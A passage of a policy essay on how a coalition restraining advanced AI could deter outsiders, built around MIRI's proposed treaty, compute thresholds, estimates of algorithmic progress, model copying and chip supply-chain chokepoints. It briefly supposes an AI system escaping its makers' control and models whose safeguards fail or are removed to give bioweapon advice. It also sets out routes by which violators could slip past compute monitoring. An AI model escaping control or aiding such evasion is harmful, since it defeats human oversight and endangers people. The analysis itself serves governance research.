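# Enforcing technological restraint against outsiders when many actors hold advanced AI

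## What a restraint coalition must do to deter outsiders

Most states have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and biological and chemical weapons under later conventions. These treaties bind only the states that join them, so those states also need a policy towards everyone else. A *restraint coalition* is a group of states that gives up a dangerous technology and penalizes others who pursue it. An *outsider* is a state, firm or private group that has not accepted the coalition's limits, and a *violator* is any actor, member or outsider, that pursues the forbidden technology.

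Researchers have proposed restraint coalitions for artificial intelligence (AI), some intended to last for decades. Enforcement looks possible in large part because only a handful of countries make the most advanced chips. It looks harder in a *multipolar* world, where no single power or pair of powers can bring most other states into line, and harder still once many states, firms and private groups have their own advanced AI.

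### Why outsiders matter

A state that gives up a useful technology falls behind those that keep it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate how quickly this would happen with AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far superintelligence is beyond today's most advanced AI. A government that expects rivals to overtake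 it has little reason to stop, so this expectation can keep a coalition from forming.

The other problem is that one violator may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If a country stays out of a climate treaty, the emissions cuts that other countries make still help. Partial compliance doesn't bring the same benefit when the banned technology could kill people everywhere. Economists call this kind of safety a weakest-link good, because the least careful participant sets the level of safety for everyone. In a post about countries that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI adds that partial adoption slows down cautious developers and lets reckless ones pull ahead.

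These two worries call for different degrees of strictness. A coalition that mainly fears losing ground can tolerate an outsider that lags by several years, but one that expects the first superintelligence to kill everyone cannot accept a single success at any date. Some of the disagreement about whether enforcement is feasible comes from this difference in standards, since a system that stops nine violators in ten would satisfy the first coalition but would still leave the second expecting catastrophe.

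### Restraint on AI and restraint on what AI makes cheap

A coalition may forbid more capable AI, or another technology that AI makes easier, such as pathogen design. Enforcing one ban would be quite different from enforcing the other.

If the coalition forbids more capable AI, it has to detect large training runs or the research that leads to them. Frontier training takes thousands of specialized, expensive chips, and Scher and colleagues base their whole verification scheme on that fact. The temptation to defy the ban is also large, because a state or firm that built a far more capable system and kept control of it could expect great wealth and military power.

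An AI model that can help design pathogens may already exist when the coalition bans such work. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so counting large chip clusters does little to reveal who is designing a virus. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a system that can do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, and that controls on use are more invasive. A plague is of little use to most states for conquest because it comes back across the border. A small group seeking mass death may still want one, and such a group may own nothing that trade sanctions could target.

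Restraining AI can also restrain other dangerous technologies that AI helps develop. Scher and colleagues name biological weapons as a possible AI-enabled technology for which attack is cheap and defense infeasibly hard, and they count such misuse among the risks that a halt on AI would reduce. A halt would keep future models from getting better at pathogen design. It would do much less about what existing models can already do, because the proposed agreement keeps current AI applications available.

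### When a penalty deters

Some simple bookkeeping helps to keep the parts of enforcement apart. It borrows its logic from the economics of crime, where an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the likelihood and severity of punishment. The terms are a device for sorting arguments, and the numbers below are invented. An outsider has reason to hold back if

p × f × (S − R) > G

where

- p is the chance that the coalition detects the violation and attributes it in time (*attribution* means establishing who is responsible, which can fail even when everyone knows that a violation occurred);
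- f is the chance that the coalition then carries out the penalty;
- S is the harm that the penalty does to the violator;
- R is the part of that harm that *patrons* make good, a patron being a state that supplies, finances or protects a violator;
- G is the value of the forbidden capability to the outsider, after the cost of developing it.

This is the deterrence condition. The coalition must also meet a budget condition. It persists only if its *enforcement burden*, the amount it must spend to watch and penalize every actor able to violate, stays below what its members will pay. Strengthening deterrence makes the budget condition harder to meet. More inspectors raise p and heavier sanctions raise S, but inspectors cost money, and sanctions also hurt the states that impose them.

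Suppose the outsider values the capability at 50 and would lose 100 under the full penalty, in arbitrary units. The table starts with a well-functioning coalition and then shows weaker versions of it.

| Case | p | f | S | R | G | p × f × (S − R) | Does the penalty deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition in good order | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 57.6 | Yes |
| Only detection weakens | 0.5 | 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 36.0 | No |
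| Only resolve weakens | 0.8 | 0.7 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 44.8 | No |
| Only patrons do more | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 36.0 | No |
| All three together | 0.5 | 0.7 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 17.5 | No |

With these numbers, any one of the three changes ends deterrence, because the terms multiply and the starting margin was small. To deter the outsider in the last row by severity alone, the coalition would have to raise S from 100 to about 193, but members who balk at imposing a penalty of 100 would hardly be more willing to impose one almost twice as heavy.

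The deterrence condition depends on the outsider's own estimate of each term, especially G. A government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own population, puts G below zero and needs no deterring. Governments and firms that doubt the danger, or think they can manage it, are harder to deter. Persuasion therefore reduces the need for enforcement, and Scher and colleagues rely on it heavily, expecting other countries to sign once they understand the risks better. The condition also has to hold for the outsider with the strongest temptation and the best protection, since deterring the average one is no use if a single success is enough.

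Timing also matters, so p counts only detection *in time*. The prospect of punishment years later can still deter a burglar, but a state that has acquired a decisive weapon can use it to fend off the penalty. f then falls towards zero because the enforcers no longer dare to act. If the forbidden thing is an AI system that escapes its makers' control, there may be nobody left to punish or to impose the penalty. A late penalty still has some deterrent effect where success brings a modest advantage, such as a somewhat better commercial model, because sanctions would still hurt the owner. That effect weakens as the advantage becomes more decisive.

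The coalition has to notice a violation, agree on a response and act within the violator's breakout time, which is the time between deciding to flout the limits and succeeding. Scher and colleagues say this may be a weakness of their own plan, because it leaves AI chips in existence and a state that decided to defy the agreement might succeed quickly. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues keep the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and say they are optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough. This is a judgment, since they do not estimate the breakout time or how long the coalition would take to respond.

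### The MIRI agreement

The proposal, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, is a useful running example because it includes draft treaty text and deals with outsiders explicitly. It would restrict AI itself. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. The halt would last until researchers could show, with a track record of years, that they knew how to make superintelligence safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

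The agreement's main limits are on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would prevent anyone from legally training either from scratch. They defend such low limits by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities.

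To make the ceilings enforceable, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 *H100-equivalents* together outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak in the number format common in training. Running at half that rate, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the cluster limit is a real physical barrier to the forbidden runs. They would need only about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, so the limit does little to prevent runs that merely need approval. For those, the coalition would depend on people obeying the rule or on other ways of detecting unapproved runs.

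The agreement also restricts research, because *algorithmic progress* (better methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability) would otherwise let ever smaller clusters do dangerous work. Scher and colleagues think the research restrictions can be verified through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

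MIRI first describes inducements for outside countries to join. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Poorer members would get technical assistance and help with costs, and the large founding economies would take on most of the monitoring in the early years, when it is most expensive. Non-members would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials and other inputs. They would also lose access to the coalition's chips and chipmaking machines. The lost benefits and trade measures are part of S. Denying chips affects G, because a capability is worth less to pursue if it takes many years and a great deal of money to develop.

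Another set of rules applies to people rather than hardware. Members and their citizens could not fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or equip forbidden research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue it would risk arrest. Former AI developers would get paid placements in safer research, which would also make them more expensive for a rogue program to hire. People who exposed violations would get protection and asylum.

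If any actor, member or not, credibly moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would apply what the agreement calls protective actions. These would start with sanctions, escalate to cyber operations against the project, and end with seizing or disabling hardware or, in extreme cases, destroying it. It is unclear whether states would dare to take the later steps against a country that can retaliate. Inspectors could demand access within 24 hours when credible concerns arose. The technical body could tighten thresholds immediately when delay posed a security risk, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the Council objected. A state that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its own clusters and would stay liable to protective actions afterwards, though it is hard to see who would enforce this against either founder. MIRI includes the withdrawal clause because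 the members would hold most of the world's AI hardware, which would make a departing member more dangerous than most countries that never joined.

MIRI cites two precedents: North Korea, which faced crippling sanctions after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and Iran, whose nuclear program others have repeatedly sabotaged. North Korea is an awkward precedent because it got its weapons despite the severe penalty, so either its rulers set G very high or the other terms were too weak. MIRI says that adherence to the agreement should ideally be at least equal to that of the nuclear treaty. The world has survived that level of adherence with nuclear weapons, but on MIRI's own premises a single equivalent of North Korea in superintelligence would be enough to cause the catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

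### How non-members could undermine it

The most obvious danger is that an outsider builds superintelligence, but MIRI lists many others. Every outsider adds to the enforcement burden, because the coalition has to monitor even those that turn out to pose no threat. The cost is highest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share it. Small countries are the most likely to hesitate over it, since monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and their intelligence services are less developed.

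Members could also cheat by moving forbidden research to an outside country that inspectors do not reach. This would lower p and, once other members suspected it, damage the trust that holds the agreement together. Researchers could also leave on their own. Very few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of departures would disproportionately strengthen a foreign program.

A state outside the coalition might also race to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Other governments that noticed would probably try sabotage. But if members with their own chips doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and race too, even before the outsider had achieved anything.

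Some of the dangers are technical. An outsider might develop a model more capable than any the coalition allows, which would be more dangerous just to run. It might also keep improving chips and algorithms, so that forbidden work needed smaller clusters. MIRI thinks a state with little computing power would need many years of such research to cancel the coalition's advantage.

The remaining items are commercial. Firms outside the coalition could undercut firms inside it because they wouldn't bear its compliance costs, and the firms losing business would lobby their governments not to join. Firms in non-member countries would also lobby to stay out, because they would keep the profits from working close to superintelligence while everyone shared the damage from a disaster. Reluctance could then spread to more careful firms that compete with them.

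Most of these routes depend on how members, or countries that might have joined, respond to the outsider. An outsider can bring the coalition down without coming anywhere near superintelligence if its presence makes membership seem not worthwhile, so the budget condition can fail while the deterrence condition still holds.

### What exists in late 2026

No government has adopted the MIRI agreement or anything close to it, and Scher and colleagues themselves said in 2025 that the political will was missing. Diplomacy on AI has since picked up. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' announcements, which differ little except that the US one uses "Super Intelligence",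 the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, led a first round of talks the same month, and the next was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements had not specified who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. These plans do not limit what either country may build. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on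 brakes" and put its lead over China at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, though the Chinese account of the talks included a pledge to cooperate more on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

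Bessent afterwards told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions. That would limit how AI is used, but not how it is developed. No written statement contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The summary of the same day's joint declaration with President Vladimir Putin of Russia in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists United Nations reform, fuel, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI. Putin said that the declaration would force nobody to comply.

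Pax Silica looks more like a coalition. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 as a partnership on AI and supply-chain security. On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed its San Francisco Declaration. The State Department's text, which Tulsa Today reprinted in *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as a shared endeavor and commits the signatories to setting up working groups to support AI-led growth and economic security. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) explains that the sensitive technologies are those that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Officials at the signing were still discussing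 what the five proposed groups could deliver in six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). When India joined in February, the announcement, which News India Times published as *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026), presented the partnership as an answer to "restrictive, fear-based regulatory regimes".

None of these is a restraint coalition. The dialogue has no limits to enforce, and the Shenzhen summit produced no written limits on AI development. The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration give up nothing, since they intend to build advanced AI and keep its ingredients from rivals. Pax Silica already does some of what a restraint coalition would need to do, such as agreeing on which goods to protect and coordinating enforcement of controls. But its ten signatories do not include Taiwan or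 the Netherlands, which MIRI says hold crucial links in the chip supply chain.

The controls also conflict with the MIRI agreement, which needs the United States and China as joint founders who withhold chips from everyone outside it. In late 2026 the United States is instead withholding chips from China. By Tseng's account, the US Commerce Department released a rule on the day of the signing to stop companies headquartered in China from accessing advanced American chips through data centers in third countries. The rule took effect on the day that Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), and Chinese ministries objected.

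## How cheaper development multiplies the actors to be watched

Export controls raise the price of building advanced AI, but once someone has demonstrated a capability, its price tends to fall. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, August 2026), published by the American policy research institution RAND, models how this affects governments that want to keep dangerous AI capabilities from actors they don't trust. The model adds time to the budget condition, because enforcement that members can afford today may become unaffordable even if nobody changes policy.

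### A burden that grows by itself

In Sytsma's model, each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with what acquiring it would cost. (The difference is G in the deterrence condition.) After the first demonstration, the cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so actors that used to find the capability too expensive now find it worth acquiring. The regime will tolerate some access, but private demand grows past that amount, and the regime has to hold back the excess. It fails if the enforcement burden exceeds what it can sustain.

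A restraint coalition has less leeway than this regime because it allows no access to the forbidden technology. It therefore leaves all demand for the technology unmet, including any from its own members.

A few lines of algebra can represent these steps. The notation and numbers are illustrative, not Sytsma's. An actor wants the capability if its value to that actor exceeds the current cost. If N is the number of such actors and A the number that the coalition tolerates, the enforcement burden is

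B = F + k × (N − A)

where F is the part of the burden that stays the same however many actors there are, and k is the extra cost of watching one more. The coalition fails when B exceeds M, the most that its members will pay. Suppose that A is zero, that M is $2 billion a year, and that each tenfold fall in cost multiplies the interested actors by five.

| Cost of the capability | Actors who want it | Yearly burden at $25 million per actor | Yearly burden at $1 billion plus $1 million per actor |
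|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4 | $0.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| $100 million | 20 | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| $10 million | 100 | $2.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $1 million | 500 | $12.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $100,000 | 2,500 | $62.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

Watching actors one by one is cheap at first but exceeds the budget by the third row, while the method with high fixed costs stays within budget until the fifth. Sytsma therefore advises governments to invest in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

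Sytsma concludes that a regime of this kind fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The simplified version also fails only under three conditions, though they may not match Sytsma's exactly: the cost of development keeps falling, many more actors want the capability at the lower price, and watching each of them costs enough that the total exceeds M. Governments can slow the fall in cost and choose a cheaper way of watching, but they have less influence over how many actors would want the capability.

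Export controls and rules on cloud computing raise the cost of development. In Sytsma's account, they change the decision of actors who would only just find development worthwhile, and the delay they create is limited by how fast the cost is falling. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, a control that multiplies it by m creates a delay of ln m / ln g years. A control that tripled the cost would create a delay of one year at g = 3, just under six months at g = 10 and about three months at g = 60.

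The number of actors also affects how closely the coalition has to watch each one. If each actor independently had a 1 percent chance per year of succeeding in secret, the chance of at least one success in a given year would be about 5 percent with five actors and about 63 percent with a hundred. To bring the risk from a hundred actors back down to 5 percent, the coalition would have to cut each actor's chance to about 0.05 percent. So k probably rises with N, at least for a coalition that cannot accept a single success.

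### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers studying the falling cost of AI mostly measure algorithmic progress, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability shrinks each year. Their headline estimates range from about 3x to 60x, partly because they measure different things.

The best-known figure, 3x, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It covers 2012 to 2023 and applies only to *pre-training*, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the figure's 95 percent confidence interval as 1.5x to 64x.

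Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI), and assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute and b the quality of its methods. (This k and F have nothing to do with the enforcement costs above.) Models in the same family share their methods, so comparing them reveals k, the effect of compute alone. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Only twelve models stand behind k, and the possible rates run from 1x to 50x. When Ho and colleagues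 looked instead at the models with the best methods at each date, they got about 9x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how quickly latecomers can match an existing capability. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it tracks the least training compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on a benchmark index. That minimum fell by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of about 60x. MIRI's best guess for the following year was 20x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

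This catch-up rate includes *distillation*, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older and usually larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of compute in the final training run. MIRI's choice to include them is more relevant to a coalition, since a violator would use whatever existing models it could get.

The method is noisy, however, with rates for individual scores ranging from about 2x to about 30,000x a year. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that newer models can look more efficient than they are because developers tune them to the benchmarks. But for the next year's reduction at one level of capability, the post's central guess was 20-fold and the commenter's was about 13-fold.

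Epoch AI's post, written by someone who worked on some of the earlier estimates, gives a guess of about 10x a year once post-training (the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions) is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x, but describes the evidence as shoddy. Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three figures of around 3x or 4x a year and argues that they describe different processes, including the falling cost of running models, which it attributes mostly to distillation.

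### Sixteen chips and a frontier run

The MIRI agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At half of peak speed, 16 H100s perform 8 × 10^15 operations a second, or about 2.5 × 10^23 a year. Repeating a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the largest of 2025, would therefore take such a cluster about 1,980 years. If better methods reduce the computation needed by a factor of g each year, then after ln 1,980 / ln g years the same cluster could match that run in one year.

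| Algorithmic progress per year | Source of the rate | Years until 16 H100s could match the run in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 6.9 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 |
| 10x | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.3 |
| 20x | MIRI, best guess | 2.5 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 1.9 |

On these figures, about $500,000 worth of 2025 hardware could match that year's most expensive training run within two to seven years. A violator with a hidden cluster a hundred times as large would need 2.7 years if progress runs at 3x a year, or 1.3 years at 10x.

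Hardware details change the answer less than one might expect because the compute needed falls exponentially. A number format that doubled the chips' speed would save about eight months if that compute fell 3x a year, and two months if it fell 60x a year. Memory may be the bigger obstacle, since 16 chips don't have enough for a frontier run today. A method that used a two-thousandth of the compute would probably also use a smaller model, but this is an assumption in the calculation.

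It also covers only the recovery of a known capability. A violator who wanted superintelligence would have to catch up with the frontier and then advance it, with nobody ahead to show what works and no better model to learn from. The catch-up rates are weak evidence of how fast that second stage would go.

### Whether progress would continue under a halt

Researchers measured all these rates while developers were buying more compute every year and publishing much of their work. A halt would stop the growth in compute and forbid most of the publishing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1x a year, and ask how much of the apparent progress in methods came from that growth.

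Researchers trained small language models, changing one component at a time to measure how much compute each innovation saved. Together, the innovations they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Including estimates from other research for untested innovations, the total was still below a factor of 100, far less than the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

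Most of the missing gain, they argue, comes from innovations that save more compute as models get larger. The main one was the move from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they estimate that the earliest transformers alone gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies that by 3.7. With the smaller innovations, the total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year. If that rate continued, the 2025 run would come within reach of the 16-chip cluster in about ten years.

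The rate might not continue under a cap on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes it as established that past progress has favoured large scales, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only when developers have enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a developer confined to small clusters would gain little from methods that suit big ones.

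But 16 H100s are enough to benefit from the scale-dependent gains identified in this research. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold over the period for runs of 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 completes in about 20 seconds. They take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the compute budget of a notable model in 2023, and the unmonitored cluster could do 19 times that in a year. Scale-dependence would hold a violator back only for future innovations that need still larger runs to be effective.

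The finding itself is also open to doubt. Epoch AI pointed out that an early version of the paper used experiments of at most about 10^18 FLOP to draw conclusions about runs 100,000 times larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in how performance scales, using a statistical fit to published models, and found them negligible. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data and covered no innovations after 2023.

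Data may matter more than model design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. On the simplest reading of its results, which the post calls naive, most of the progress up to 2024 came from better collection and filtering of text. This would be bad news for a coalition, because good datasets are already public and anyone can copy them. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

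A cap on compute would also make new methods harder to discover. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that a University of Chicago team, drawing on a literature review and small tests, concluded that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues note that a valuable method may look unremarkable in a small test. Outsiders who could not run large tests would therefore waste effort on methods that fail at scale and overlook some that would work.

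A research ban would have to slow algorithmic progress a great deal for the limit to hold for decades. Progress would have to average no more than about 1.3x a year for 16 chips to still need more than a year to match the 2025 run after thirty years. At 1.5x, the limit would hold for about 19 years. Even at 1.3x, if a violator obtained unpublished methods that saved another factor of ten, the limit would fail about nine years sooner. None of the estimates above comes from a period of restrictions, so nobody can say with confidence that a ban would slow progress to 1.3x. It might, since there are few researchers and the coalition would control the large clusters, but the margin for error is small.

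Progress could also speed up under a halt if violators could hand the research to AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Limits on hardware would then no longer prevent sudden gains. Epoch AI's post predicts that a shortage of compute would slow such a loop considerably, but still gives roughly a 15 percent chance that automated research would produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. That would shorten the 1,980-year run to about a week.

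### Copying a model

A violator who can copy a trained model doesn't need to wait for training to get cheaper. A trained model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, and a one-terabyte drive can hold a trillion of them at one byte each. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that anyone can copy weights instantly, while nuclear weapons take billions of dollars, advanced technology and years of development. Someone who steals weights needs only enough chips to run the model, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to enrich uranium.

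In the terms of Sytsma's model, the cost of training falls each year, while the cost of copying drops to almost nothing as soon as someone steals or publishes the weights. N then jumps to include every interested actor with suitable hardware, and the coalition cannot recall the copies. An outsider that trained a forbidden model and released it would turn one violation into thousands.

Some developers deliberately release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A commentary in the American magazine Palladium says these models appeal to firms because a firm that builds on one pays only to run it, while research and training can account for over half of a major developer's compute costs. Many people can also use frontier models through a developer's own service. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants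 in a dialogue on AI, describes frontier models as widely available at very low cost. The developer can refuse a request or close an account on its own service, but has no such control over a downloaded copy.

The time between a frontier model and an open-weight equivalent may be only months. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within a few months and with less training compute. Epoch AI considers this unsurprising if software improves several times over each year and DeepSeek used distillation. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it was distilled from, with about 3 percent of that model's training compute.

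Distillation does not let a developer surpass the best existing models with the same compute, which affects which bans a coalition can enforce. If the coalition forbids more capable AI before anyone builds it, the first violator has no dangerous model to copy or distill and must do the expensive development itself. If it forbids pathogen design when a capable model is already in circulation, the cost of training hardly matters. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accordingly treats three tasks separately: knowing where AI chips are, keeping the weights of potentially catastrophic models from rogue actors, and preventing those actors from using such capabilities. A coalition that tracked chips but neglected weights would not catch people who copy models instead of training them.

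### When AI does the research for other technologies

AI can also make other forbidden technologies easier to develop, by doing work that would otherwise require experts. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that wanted to kill large numbers of people, invested heavily in producing anthrax, but it lacked someone who understood the organism and grew a vaccine strain that was harmless to humans. Few people have that expertise, and most of them would refuse to help. A model with comparable knowledge could give the same advice to any number of groups at once if its safeguards failed or a user removed them.

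A state working alone usually lacks foreign specialists and training. An AI system that could plan experiments, interpret failures and suggest corrections would replace some of the expertise the coalition had cut off, so the embargo on expertise would be less effective. The system would not supply equipment or materials, which is why Sytsma looks to those for longer-lasting control. A state that already has experienced laboratories would gain less from the system's advice than one starting from nothing.

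Epoch AI raises the possibility that soon after frontier models can help novices develop biological weapons, falling costs will let novices train such models themselves. This depends on rapid progress that many actors can replicate. If progress cut the compute needed for training tenfold each year, a model that first cost $100 million to train would cost $100,000 three years later, even if chips got no cheaper. A group with a leaked copy of the model could use it without waiting for training costs to fall.

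Most of the growth in N would then come from small groups and individuals. There are fewer than 200 states, and most would gain little from a plague. The number of small groups has no such limit, and a coalition that budgeted for watching governments could find that it has never heard of most of the new actors.

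## Scarce inputs and how their control erodes

Training an advanced model, unlike copying one, requires many specialized chips. Nearly all of the best ones come from a supply chain that a few governments could close. Closing it to violators strengthens deterrence by lowering G and adding to S, but only until violators can get good enough chips elsewhere.

### The AI chip chain

A *chokepoint* is an input with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. Denial hurts only if buyers have no substitute and newcomers would need years to make the input themselves. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an input is even easier to control if it is expensive and complex. Governments can trace a $400 million sale far more easily than a $40,000 one. A newcomer would also have to master several other difficult technologies first, and governments could watch the suppliers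 and specialists in each.

The post's example is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that each machine ships in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. The later steps have more suppliers.

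| Step | What it contributes | Leading suppliers outside China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Prints the finest circuit patterns | One: ASML |
| Advanced logic fabrication | Makes the processor | Three: TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy | Three: SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
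| Advanced packaging | Joins processor and memory in one unit | About five: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (United States) |

TSMC makes most AI chips, so there is less choice at the second step than the count suggests. The chain is also harder to copy than a list of four steps implies. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures showing that chipmaking takes more than 1,000 process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialized chemicals. It describes the toolmakers as complementary, meaning a factory can't replace one with another, and adds that factories need a continuing supply of spare parts and service engineers. A country that a coalition cuts off has to replace every link it lacks, so the coalition needs to control only one link that nobody can replace.

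Restricting some links in the supply chain takes longer to have an effect than restricting others. If the Netherlands stopped exporting EUV machines, factories that already own them would keep making chips until they ran short of parts and servicing. Stopping production quickly would require cooperation from the governments with authority over the factories, above all Taiwan's.

A chokepoint that rests on know-how only one firm has should outlast one that rests on a shortage, because new factories can end a shortage within a few years. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production. Shortages of memory and packaging were therefore likely to stall growth first. Both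 also look like good places to apply controls, even if only for a few years, because limits there would affect little besides AI, while limits on advanced logic would also affect phones and ordinary computers.

CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, points out that Nvidia's older H200 uses the same limited manufacturing capacity as its newer chips. While the shortage lasts, a coalition that rewarded compliant countries with older chips would therefore have to give up some newer ones.

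### Why denial encourages substitutes

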